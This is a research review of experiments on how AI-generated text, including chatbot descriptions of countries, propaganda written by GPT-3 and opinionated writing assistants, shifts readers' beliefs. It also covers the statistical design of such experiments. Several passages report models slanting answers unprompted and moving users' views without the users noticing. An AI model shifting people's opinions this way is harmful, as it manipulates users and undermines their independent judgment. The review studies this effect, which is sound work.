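If the shift shrinks by a fifth, from 0.14 to 0.112, the trade is worth making only when the correlation is above 0.6. Without any gain in precision, detecting the smaller shift would take 1,250 readers per group instead of 800. A correlation of 0.7 reduces that to about 638, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it only to 938. Jordan and colleagues asked about issues such as foreign aid, on which many Americans have opinions, and people may answer less consistently about Tunisia. Researchers should therefore measure the correlation in a pilot study before relying on it.

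### Coming back weeks later

A difference measured two minutes after reading could be gone by the evening. Haaland and colleagues therefore recommend follow-up surveys, and suggest making them more convincing by presenting them as unrelated studies, with a different layout and consent form. People who don't connect the two surveys have no reason to give the answers they think the first researchers wanted.

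Follow-ups need more readers than most researchers plan for. If a shift of 0.14 standard deviations fades to 0.07, detecting it takes 3,200 readers per group who return for the follow-up. Readers' later answers also tend to correlate less with their first answers as time passes, so adjusting for the first answers reduces the required sample by less. When a follow-up finds no shift, it is often only because the study was too small to detect the shift that remained.

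### How a result can mislead

#### Demand effects

A reader who gets three paragraphs about terrorism and is then asked how safe Tunisia is may guess the hypothesis and give the answer the researchers seem to want. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) signalled to participants what the researchers hoped to see, to measure how far such guesses could move answers. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They describe typical demand effects as probably modest, but an effect of 0.13 could account for nearly all of a shift of 0.14.

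This is less alarming because the bounds come from deliberate hints, which a normal study doesn't give, and because demand creates a false difference only if it affects the two groups differently. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) told randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected, in studies with more than 12,000 people, and the results hardly changed. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses researcher Gaurav Sood's suggestion that participants may not have responded to the hints because they weren't paying attention. If so, they would not absorb much of a country profile either. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the later evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to address the problem.

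An experiment using country profiles mainly needs filler countries. All participants also read short profiles of, say, Portugal and Uruguay, and rate several countries before and after reading, so that Tunisia doesn't stand out. The fillers have to be identical in both groups and appear in random order, because the Pennsylvania interviews suggested that reading about one country affects how people judge the next. They also provide a check, because if ratings of Uruguay differ between the groups, something other than the Tunisia text is probably responsible. Algeria would be a poor filler, since readers may reasonably apply what they learn about Tunisia to its neighbour.

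At the end of the experiment, researchers can ask participants what they thought it was about. If only those who guessed correctly show a shift, a likely cause is that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, though they may also be the people who read most carefully.

#### Questions that repeat the text

If a profile calls Tunisia "unstable" and the questionnaire asks how unstable it is, readers can just repeat the word. A shift that appears on that question but not on a reworded one, such as whether they expect the government to last another year, is a sign of this. Similarly, someone who has just read that an attack killed 22 people may start from 22 when estimating something else. Haaland and colleagues suggest testing for this with an irrelevant number and asking about the same belief on a different scale.

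#### Inattention and dropout

People who don't read the text can't be influenced by it. If a fifth of each group skips it, the measured shift falls from 0.14 to 0.112, and the study needs 1,250 participants per group instead of 800. The size of the problem depends on where researchers recruit. Jordan and colleagues excluded anyone who failed at least two of six quality checks, which removed about 12% of respondents from the survey marketplace Lucid but only 1% from its competitor Prolific.

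Attention checks should come before participants read the text. A grim profile may hold people's attention better than a balanced one, so removing people who fail a check given after the text could leave two groups that are no longer alike.

Dropout can have the same effect. Suppose that a tenth of the people given the skewed text find it upsetting and leave, and that they would have rated Tunisia 35 out of 100. The rest average 52, and readers of the balanced text average 55. The measured shift is −3 points, but with everyone included the skewed group would have averaged 50.3, a shift of −4.7. A higher dropout rate in one group is a warning sign, so researchers need to report how many people started in each.

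#### Too many outcomes

Testing many outcomes makes false positives more likely. A warning sign is when a paper emphasises one effect, such as a change in the perceived honesty of Tunisian officials, without explaining why that question mattered most. Researchers can prevent this by preregistering the study, which means publicly recording the main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before they collect data. They can still change the plan later, but readers will be able to see that they did. Jordan and colleagues, for instance, state that they replaced one planned analysis with a simpler one.

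If five outcomes are equally important, a stricter threshold of 1% for each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% or less. Detecting a shift of 0.14 then requires about 1,190 readers per group instead of 800.

### When a study finds nothing

"No significant difference" can mean that the text had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test distinguishes these two cases. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest shift they would care about, for example 0.14 in either direction. They then calculate the range of shifts compatible with the data, normally a 90% confidence interval. If the whole range lies between −0.14 and 0.14, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than 0.14.

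Suppose two studies each measure a shift of 0.02. With 800 readers per group, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.10, so the first study rules out a shift of 0.14. With 50 per group, it runs from −0.31 to 0.35. The second study is compatible with no effect, a large effect, or an effect in the opposite direction, so it isn't evidence that biased text is harmless.

### Simulated readers

Because recruiting thousands of readers is expensive, some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In *Debiasing International Attitudes*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated how Americans' views of China changed from 2005 to 2025. They built about 2,000 profiles from a national survey and posts on X, and used 50 of them as agents in each run. In every simulated year, each agent saw 50 real headlines about China, chose five articles to read, updated its opinions and answered a question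 modelled on Pew's annual poll.

With GPT-4o as the model, the agents' average opinion fell over time, as it did in the polls, but was much too negative. The average error was 28.9%, which dropped to 14.3% when a second agent criticised the articles before the simulated reader responded. Qwen3-14b, a Chinese model, did worse, with an error of 24.9% even with the critic.

The agents' instructions explain part of the problem. After reading, an agent had to give a new score for every topic the news had affected, and the prompt included the rule "you cannot keep the same value as before". Because this rule requires opinions to change, the simulation can't show whether a text changes them. Real people often keep the same value. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues that compared separate groups, 70% of answers were identical before and after. The agents also had to read about China every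 year, which many Americans don't, and they almost never answered "don't know".

Even a perfect match with the polls would not have shown how people react to a text. American opinion of China fell for many reasons, and researchers can't use the polls to separate the effect of news articles from that of a trade war or a pandemic. The models may also have learned about the decline from their training data and reproduced it without being influenced by the articles. The critic may have improved the match simply because the agents were too negative and anything that made them more positive would have helped. To test simulated readers properly, researchers would have to record the simulation's predictions for new texts, run the same experiment on people, and compare the differences between groups in the two experiments.

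Another problem with using language models to simulate readers is that the models may themselves be biased about countries. Sukiennik and colleagues also swapped China and the United States in the articles, and the results suggested that each model favored the country where its developers are based. A model that is biased about Tunisia is a poor substitute for a reader who has no opinion of it. Simulated readers can help find confusing questions before a study starts, but they can't replace human participants.

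### A complete design

Suppose researchers want to know whether British adults think daily life in Tunisia is more dangerous after reading a chatbot's default description of the country than after reading a balanced one. They decide that the smallest shift worth detecting is 0.10.

**Texts.** The researchers ask the chatbot to describe Tunisia in 80 separate conversations and record the date and the model version. Specialists with different politics agree on the subjects a fair description should cover. Editors then write a balanced version of each answer, matching its length and tone. They correct factual errors in both versions so that no participant is left believing a false claim, though the study may then understate the effect of the unedited answers. The researchers also have the chatbot write 30 deliberately hostile profiles, and the editors correct factual errors in these too.

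Detecting a shift of 0.10 takes 1,568 independent readers per group, or 800 if beliefs are also measured before reading and the two measures correlate at 0.7. The researchers first run a pilot with 100 people to check that correlation and make sure the questions are clear, but the pilot is far too small to estimate the effect. They then recruit 1,200 people for each of the two main groups, assign 15 to each text, and expect to lose 15%. If answers from readers of the same text correlate at 0.02, the remaining 1,020 people in each group are equivalent to about 826 independent readers. Another 360 people read the hostile profiles, which is enough to detect a shift of about 0.14 from the balanced version.

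After an attention check, participants rate how safe daily life is in eight countries, including Tunisia, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read three profiles in random order, one of Tunisia and two, of Portugal and Uruguay, that are the same for everyone. Afterward they rate the eight countries again, answer the other questions about Tunisia, and say what they think the study was about.

The preregistered main analysis compares safety ratings between the default and balanced groups, adjusting for each person's first rating and for which text they read. The other questions are secondary. The researchers plot the results for each text separately and report dropout in each group. If they find no significant shift, they test whether they can rule out a shift as large as 0.10. They can do so if the measured shift is within about 0.04 of zero, which has roughly a three in four chance of happening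 if the true shift is zero.

Four weeks later, the same people answer a follow-up survey that looks unrelated to the experiment and covers several countries. If 70% return and the correlation between their first and follow-up ratings has fallen to 0.5, the survey can reliably detect only a shift of about 0.14 or more. The researchers therefore state in advance that a null result in the follow-up won't show that the effect has disappeared.

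Explaining the study on the first day would spoil the follow-up, so participants agree at the start to receive a full debriefing later. The debriefing tells them which profile they read and who wrote it, and includes the balanced version. People who read the hostile profiles are debriefed on the first day and don't take part in the follow-up, so that they aren't left with that picture of Tunisia for a month. Everyone else, including those who dropped out, is debriefed once the follow-up closes.

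## What experiments with generated text about countries have found

No published experiment appears to have given some readers a chatbot's default description of a country and others a fairer one, then compared what the two groups believed about the country. Several come close. Some used AI text about foreign affairs but measured agreement with single claims. Others changed only what people knew about the source, and one used nearly this design but with pictures instead of text.

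### Propaganda written by GPT-3

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3 could write text as persuasive as real propaganda. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

The researchers started with six short articles from covert campaigns, probably run on behalf of Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to imitate. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers also reduced each original to a single claim, such as that the United States attacked Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region.

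Each participant first rated four of the six claims without reading anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics, which were chosen at random, and rated those claims.

| What participants had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| An article by GPT-3, leaving out two that didn't make the claim | 45.6% |
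| An article by GPT-3, written from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, written from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

The effect is large, and it was fairly consistent across parties, ages and news habits. If opinions follow a bell curve, going from 24.4% to 43.5% is a shift of about half a standard deviation, compared with 0.14 standard deviations for GPT-4o's default summaries in the history experiment. The 52.7% is probably too high, however, because the researchers picked the best articles based on participants' responses in the same experiment. Some of those articles will have scored well partly by luck, so a propagandist choosing articles in advance would probably get a lower figure.

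An ordinary chatbot answer would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers prompted GPT-3 to argue for a particular claim throughout an article, then asked participants about that same claim. Some participants may have agreed because they had just read it and knew nothing else about the subject, and the researchers did not ask them again a week later.

Another limitation is that participants in the control condition had read nothing on the topic, rather than a balanced article. A balanced article might have raised agreement a little or lowered it below 24.4%, so the effect of the slant could be smaller or larger than the 19.1-point gap. Comparing the GPT-3 text with the original articles avoids this problem but can't measure the effect of the slant, because both support the same claim.

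A bigger limitation is that the American participants were reading mostly about their own government. Four of the six claims are accusations against the United States: killing mostly civilians with drones, using sanctions to control European businesses and governments, faking reports of a chemical attack, and fighting for oil. A fifth is that Western sanctions caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Only the sixth, that Saudi Arabia promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, is mainly about the conduct of a foreign country.

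Even the Saudi claim has no obvious effect on Saudi Arabia's image. Readers might think better or worse of the Saudis for paying for the wall, depending on whether they want it built. Someone who comes to believe the claim about Syrian oil might feel sorry for Syrians, lose trust in Washington, or do neither. Goldstein and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could write effective propaganda, so they didn't ask how participants felt about any country. Their experiment is strong evidence that people will accept specific claims about foreign affairs from AI text.

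### A Russian-backed site that switched to AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, repeated much of this test with articles from a real campaign. The articles came from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied stories from other outlets word for word. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. It published some articles with the model's notes still attached, and one note mentioned a tone critical of American support for the war in Ukraine.

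The researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war from before the switch and ten from after it, and recruited 880 American adults to read them. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims substantially above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

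This result is useful to a propagandist because DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after switching to AI, apparently without losing much persuasiveness. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI writing itself, because the site also changed its sources at about the same time, from mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT to a mix of Fox News and Russian state media, and events in the war had changed too. With only ten articles from each period, one or two unusually convincing pieces could also have affected the result.

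These articles are about Ukraine, so the study comes closer to testing country image than the GPT-3 experiment did. But the survey asked readers how far they agreed "with the author of the piece" about the article's main claim. That wording keeps readers thinking about the article, and their answer doesn't measure what they now think of Ukraine. DC Weekly's best-known false story was that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. A reader who believed it might conclude that Zelensky is corrupt, that Ukrainian officials in general are corrupt, or that Ukrainians are being robbed by their leaders and deserve sympathy. To tell which, Wack and colleagues would have needed to ask questions that no article had answered, such as what share of foreign aid to Ukraine gets stolen.

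### Changing the label but not the slant

The propaganda studies varied what people read. Two other experiments varied the source cue instead.

Only one of these experiments, from the University of Fribourg's project on country reputation, measured a country's image directly. The researchers preregistered it in July 2025 under the title "When AI Talks about Nations" and posted the questionnaire. They randomised what participants were told about the source of a text about Switzerland. In the results reported in 2026, this made little difference to how credible participants found the text or to their image of Switzerland, which mostly followed the views they already held.

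The experiment wasn't designed to test whether AI text changes what people think of a country, so this result isn't evidence that it has no effect. If every group reads equally slanted text, the slant shifts all the groups by the same amount, and comparing them won't reveal it. A slanted text could have lowered everyone's opinion of Switzerland by ten points without producing any difference between the groups given different cues.

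The link with prior views does not rule out a shift either. Suppose three people rate Switzerland at 40, 60 and 80 before reading and at 35, 55 and 75 afterwards. Their earlier ratings predict their later ones perfectly, although the text lowered every rating by five points. Switzerland also has a very stable image, which makes an effect harder to detect. A source cue might matter more for a country that readers know only from the text.

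#### An American or a Chinese chatbot

For *The persuasive power of large language models*, 403 American adults argued with a chatbot in April 2026. The chatbot was introduced to 181 of them as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and to the other 222 as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one, but all of them talked to GPT-4o. Over three rounds, it argued against each participant's view on one of two statements: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid.

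Participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's side on a scale from 0 to 100, the change of d = 0.59 mentioned earlier, and the label made no significant difference. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between the labels, but not one of 0.14. (The researchers also excluded 40 people, who had failed to recall the chatbot's name or nationality. The uneven groups that remained could be due to chance, or to "DiscoveryAI" being easier to forget.)

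The ten-point change is harder to interpret because no control group talked about something else, as one did in *DeliberationBench*, where it chatted about travel. The scale makes the lack of a control group more serious. The researchers aligned the scores so that a higher score meant closer to the chatbot's position. Participants had to start on the opposite side of the issue, so their first score could only be 0, 20 or 40, but their second could be anything up to 100. Careless answers therefore push the average towards the chatbot's position. If a tenth of the participants had clicked at random the second time, the average would have risen by about 2.5 points, roughly a quarter of the change, without any persuasion.

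Some of the change was probably real, though. In the transcripts, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in their arguments from round to round, and made about three times as many explicit concessions in the later rounds as in the first.

None of this concerned China. The closest the study came was asking participants how far they trusted the chatbot, after they had read the introduction but before the conversation. They rated the "Chinese" model lower on goodwill and integrity (d = 0.26) but no lower on competence. Here, opinions of a country seem to have affected opinions of a chatbot, which is the reverse of the effect at issue. The researchers didn't repeat these questions afterwards, so it is unknown whether a polite and well-informed "ZhengheAI" improved anyone's opinion of Chinese AI, let alone of China. Only ten of the 1,209 messages participants wrote insulted either chatbot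 or its origin.

The result also may not carry over to text about China. A Chinese company has no obvious interest in convincing Americans that social media does or doesn't make people stupid, but it would have an obvious reason to defend the Chinese government's record, and readers might take a chatbot's nationality into account when it did so. Repeating the experiment with questions about Xinjiang or Taiwan would be a much better test of whether source cues protect readers.

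### Ukraine policy and holiday plans

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports an experiment in which 811 people talked to a chatbot about American support for Ukraine. One version was designed to move them towards a more moderate position, while the control version confirmed what they already believed. The moderating version reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with the control, and the effect was still there a month later. This version worked equally well on liberals and conservatives, and particularly well on people who learned something new during the conversation.

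The persistence matters because few experiments of this kind check again after a month. But part of the 20 points may come from the control group drifting apart, not only from the other group coming together, because hearing one's opinion confirmed by a chatbot can harden it. A chat about travel would have been a more neutral comparison. The experiment also measured support for aid, which is an uncertain guide to changes in Ukraine's image because someone can admire Ukrainians and still oppose sending them more money.

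Tourism researchers have also studied AI-generated text about places, because they want to know what makes people visit. In at least three studies, Baek, Kim and Kim (2025, *AI-generated recommendations*) examined the effect of wording in travel recommendations. People were more inclined to visit a destination when ChatGPT described it in figurative rather than literal language. The difference was smaller when the recommendation came from a human.

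An invented example is calling Tunis "a white jewel on the sea" instead of a coastal city with many white buildings. The two descriptions contain nearly the same information, and neither is skewed in its choice of subjects. Baek and colleagues found that style alone can change whether people want to visit, which is a practical reason to match the style of the two texts in an experiment on bias. Other tourism researchers count which destinations chatbots recommend, or ask users whether they trust the recommendations, but don't vary how a country is portrayed.

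### Nearly the right design, with pictures

The closest match to the missing experiment used images instead of text. In one of the four studies in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants looked at six AI-generated pictures of Middle Eastern men, then answered a question designed to measure their bias. One set of pictures came from the image model SDXL, and every man in it had a beard. The other came from SDXL-Inc, a more inclusive version of the model, and showed more varied men. The other three studies did the same for chefs, dietitians and journalists.

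Unlike the text experiments, this study used the model's own skew, compared the skewed pictures with ones that were similar in every other way, and measured what people believed about a group. Another 135 people per question saw no pictures. Comparing the other two groups with this one helps show whether a gap between them arose because the stereotyped pictures made people more biased or because the varied ones made them less so.

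The varied pictures did reduce bias in all four studies compared with seeing nothing. Without the group that saw nothing, researchers might have attributed the whole gap between the two picture groups to the stereotyped pictures. The same could happen with text. If readers of a balanced profile of Tunisia rate the country as safer than readers of a chatbot's default answer do, the default answer may have frightened people, or it may have left their views unchanged while the balanced profile reassured its readers. Both are belief shifts under the definition used here, but the chatbot worsened readers' views of Tunisia only in the first case.

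The researchers also told some participants that the pictures were AI-generated and others that an artist had made them. The stated source made no significant difference, which fits the weak effects of source cues in the other two experiments.

Seeing six pictures of bearded men is very different from reading a country profile. The pictures and the question concern a single visible trait, which people can take in at a glance. The skew in a written answer about Tunisia is spread over several paragraphs, and readers have to notice what is missing as well as what is there. "Middle Eastern" also covers many countries, so even a large effect wouldn't show what people came to think of any one of them.

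### Chinese models and views of China

Audits have found slants in Chinese models' answers, and governments worry about the models' influence, but published studies haven't tested whether those answers change readers' beliefs. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions. In simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, 6.83% of DeepSeek's answers contained Chinese propaganda by the study's criteria, compared with 4.83% of o3-mini-high's. In traditional Chinese, the figures were 2.42% and 1.58%, and in English the gap disappeared. The paper describes this kind of bias as "capable of shaping user attitudes over time", a reasonable hypothesis that the study didn't test on readers.

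Its numbers also suggest why nobody would detect such an effect by accident. Suppose one propaganda-laden answer shifts a reader's view of China by half a standard deviation, about as much as a GPT-3 article shifted agreement with a claim, and the two models' other answers have no effect. If each person reads one random answer, the DeepSeek group will differ from the o3-mini-high group by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take 156,800 readers per group, by the formula in the previous section.

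An experiment comparing only the propaganda answers with answers free of propaganda would need 63 people per group, but it would measure the harm done by the worst answers, which most users rarely see. Which figure matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks DeepSeek a hundred such questions in simplified Chinese would get about seven answers containing propaganda, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up or fade in between. Pan and Xu found that refusals and inaccurate answers were far more common for questions about Chinese politics.

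An article from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy reports that DeepSeek, ChatGPT and the French model Mistral each describe world affairs in line with their home country's foreign policy, and calls on scholars to examine how far this shapes users' understanding. *Shaping the EU's External Image*, by Freyburg, Geisler and Vergioglou, sets out to study how biased models influence perceptions of the European Union in the countries to its east. Its three studies examine models rather than readers, covering the EU material that models absorb, differences between languages, and what happens when more EU material goes into the training data. Sukiennik and colleagues measured attitudes after reading news about China, but their readers were also language models.

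### What has been tested and what hasn't

To test whether ordinary AI text changes a country's image, an experiment needs text with a slant that nobody asked for, a comparison without that slant, and questions for readers about the country. The experiments differ in which of these they have.

| Experiment | Slant | Compared with | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Prompted | No article, or human propaganda | Agreement with claims about foreign affairs |
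| Wack and colleagues | Prompted | Baseline agreement, or older articles | Agreement with claims about the war in Ukraine |
| University of Fribourg | Not varied | Other source cues | Image of Switzerland |
| *The persuasive power of large language models* | Prompted in both groups | The other nationality label | Views on surveillance or social media |
| *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* | Prompted | A chatbot that confirmed people's views | Views on support for Ukraine |
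| Baek and colleagues | Figurative style | Literal style, or a human source | Intention to visit |
| *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* | Unprompted, in pictures | Varied pictures, or none | Bias about Middle Eastern men and three professions |

No study in the table meets all three criteria for text. The Fribourg experiment asked the relevant questions but didn't vary the slant. The study of faces did vary the relevant kind of slant, but its questions weren't about a country. The GPT-2 interview study used unprompted text about countries but had no control group.

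The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to run, because suitable texts already exist. The audit in *State media control influences large language models* produced pairs of answers about China, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. The researchers translated GPT-3.5's answers into one language for the human raters. They also found the same slant with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

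These pairs are close to ideal for testing whether slanted text changes readers' beliefs, because the slant is unprompted and both texts come from the same model and answer the same question. A researcher could give each reader one of the two answers at random, rather than asking raters which is more favourable. The researcher could then ask whether newspapers in China can criticise the president, for example, or how much the reader trusts China's government. Newer models would be a better choice than GPT-3.5, and the method works just as well with them.

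The result would show how much asking in Chinese instead of English changes beliefs. It would not show which group ended up closer to the truth, because an American model's English answer may also be slanted.

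## What slanted AI text on other subjects does to readers

Researchers have hardly tested how latent bias about countries affects readers, but they have tested latent bias in short, informative texts about American history and politics, which are much like a chatbot's description of a country. In the closest experiment, by Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o's default summaries of two historical events shifted readers' opinions by d = 0.14. This is the best available estimate of the effect of a mild, unrequested slant.

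### Four versions of a strike and a protest

The 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike and the 1968 student protests in one of four versions. One was Wikipedia's, edited to match the length of the AI summaries. For the default version, the researchers asked GPT-4o to summarize the events as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave the model typical liberal or conservative answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. The model then described the events from that point of view.

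Participants then answered questions such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use their curricula to advance social justice. A score of 3 means moderate and 4 means somewhat liberal.

| Version | Average opinion (1–5) | Shift from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

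The best evidence that slant itself changes opinions comes from comparing the liberal and conservative versions. The same model wrote both, and their readers' opinions differed by about 0.3 points, or roughly d = 0.4. The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker evidence of slant's effect because the AI summaries also had shorter sentences and were easier to read. Wikipedia may also be slanted, and the researchers don't treat it as neutral.

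After reading about a strike in 1919, participants also changed their opinions of strikes in general. Similarly, a reader who learns about one attack in Tunis could draw conclusions about how safe Tunisia is.

A shift of 0.1 is small. It is what we would see if one reader in ten answered every question one step more liberally and the other nine didn't change. Shu and colleagues describe it as a move from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. The averages, 3.47 and 3.57, happen to lie on either side of 3.5, the midpoint between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". A shift from 3.2 to 3.3 would be just as large but wouldn't cross the midpoint.

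### Why no ideological group shifted by itself

When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. This seems odd, because the overall effect should be roughly the average of the three groups' effects.

One explanation is that the groups were too small. About 478 people read each version, which gives a 58% chance of detecting a shift of 0.14. If a third of them belong to each ideological group, the chance within a group is about 24%. Even if the default summaries shifted everyone equally, all three tests would miss the effect about 44% of the time. That 44% would be lower if people with the same ideology give similar answers, since that makes shifts easier to detect. The liberal summaries had about twice as large an effect as the default summaries, and it was significant in every group, at 0.18 to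 0.21 points.

But Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian tests, which weigh the evidence for no effect against the evidence for some effect. These gave moderate support for no effect in each group. This is a reason for caution, but not a decisive one, because such a test compares zero with a range of possible effects. If many of those are large, data from a small real effect can fit zero better than they fit the range.

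The overall result could also be partly luck. As an invented example, suppose liberals average 4.2 and conservatives 2.8. If the default group had seven percentage points more liberals and seven fewer conservatives than the Wikipedia group, its average would be about 0.1 higher even if the text had no effect. Random assignment makes an imbalance that large unlikely, but we can't rule it out when a result is only just significant. Comparing liberals with liberals and conservatives with conservatives mostly removes this problem, and the effect wasn't significant in that comparison.

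The default effect is therefore plausible but needs replicating. In its favour, the researchers found similar results for both events, and GPT-4o also tended to frame other similar events in a liberal way, even without being told to act as a historian. The effects of the deliberately liberal text are much more certain.

The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives. Conservatives and moderates didn't resist the liberal summaries, so resistance to a slant readers disagree with may not fully explain this. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leanings and produced less convincing text. If so, a model that is harsh about Tunisia by default might also write an unconvincing favourable portrait on request.

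### Learning more while shifting

In the spring of 2024, the same research group, Karell and colleagues, ran two experiments on how well readers recalled facts. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a blog post by experts at the University of Washington or a ChatGPT summary. Those who read the summary answered more questions correctly (d = 0.48). This was close to a best case for ChatGPT, because the researchers had specified which facts to include.

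The second experiment was fairer because readers could answer its three questions per event from any of the four versions, including Wikipedia's. Readers of the default AI summaries again did better than Wikipedia's readers, also by d = 0.48. Knowing that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also outscored Wikipedia's readers, and those who read the conservative ones did slightly better than readers of the other AI versions.

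This second experiment appears to have used the same 1,912 people as the study of opinions, since the events, the four versions and the ethics approval number match. If so, the same readers learned more facts and became slightly more liberal. The gain in recall was more than three times as large as the shift in opinion. However, participants took the quiz straight after reading and may have forgotten the facts a week later.

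A longer quiz wouldn't reveal a shift like this, because readers of a one-sided profile of Tunisia could know every fact in it and still misjudge how typical those facts are.

### Slant in conversations and search results

Before Shu and colleagues' work, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested latent bias on people during that year's American presidential election. Of the 935 registered voters recruited, 695 discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, but all three spoke more favourably of Biden. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him.

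The researchers do not attribute all of this to the models' slant, since the models differ from other sources in many other ways. Neutral voters who heard more pro-Biden answers tended to move further towards Biden. But voters chose their own questions, so those who were already moving towards Biden might have asked ones that produced such answers.

AI summaries above search results are closer to how many people now look up a country. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people viewed mock results pages about four disputed health topics. The pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Each kind of summary shifted attitudes in the direction it stressed by about d = 0.25, even though participants could see ordinary search results on the same page. Support for policies shifted by 0.23 after summaries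 about harms, but by only a non-significant 0.04 after summaries about benefits.

The researchers chose the slant of these summaries, so 0.25 is an estimate of the effect of prompted bias. It is close to the 0.28 for the liberal history summaries. But the control group saw no summary, so part of the effect may come from reading any summary, slanted or not.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

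Some of the largest shifts in opinion occurred in people who were writing rather than reading. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had moved towards that side.

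Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led two more experiments on the same effect, published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. These writers ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone.

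*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a fixed list of the AI's arguments, which another group read before writing, had less effect than the suggestions. This comparison is the most useful part of the experiment for judging how text about countries might affect readers, because reading a list is closer to reading a chatbot's answer than writing with suggestions is. The shift of nearly half a point therefore probably overestimates the effect on someone who just reads about Tunisia, though it may be a reasonable estimate for a student who writes a school essay about the country with an AI assistant.

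About 30% of the writers accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions shifted too, so merely seeing the phrases may be enough to change opinions. But these people weren't a random sample of the writers, so the comparison between them and everyone who wrote alone is less reliable than the main result.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions again moved writers' opinions towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the opinions of people who wrote without them didn't change. After a gap of weeks, few participants are likely to have remembered their earlier answers and tried to stay consistent with them.

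Like the students who read GPT-2's articles, most participants didn't notice the slant, but this study showed that it changed their views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them.

### When warnings help

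Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a warning that did reduce persuasion.

Researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT argued against the belief over three rounds. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion, among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party and seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. A milder warning without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%.

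A third message, which said only that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, had practically no effect. People seem to discount what a chatbot says when they think it favors the other side, but not when they are told only that it may be biased. The transcripts fit this explanation, since participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning that didn't mention a political party reduced persuasion by about half across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no further difference.

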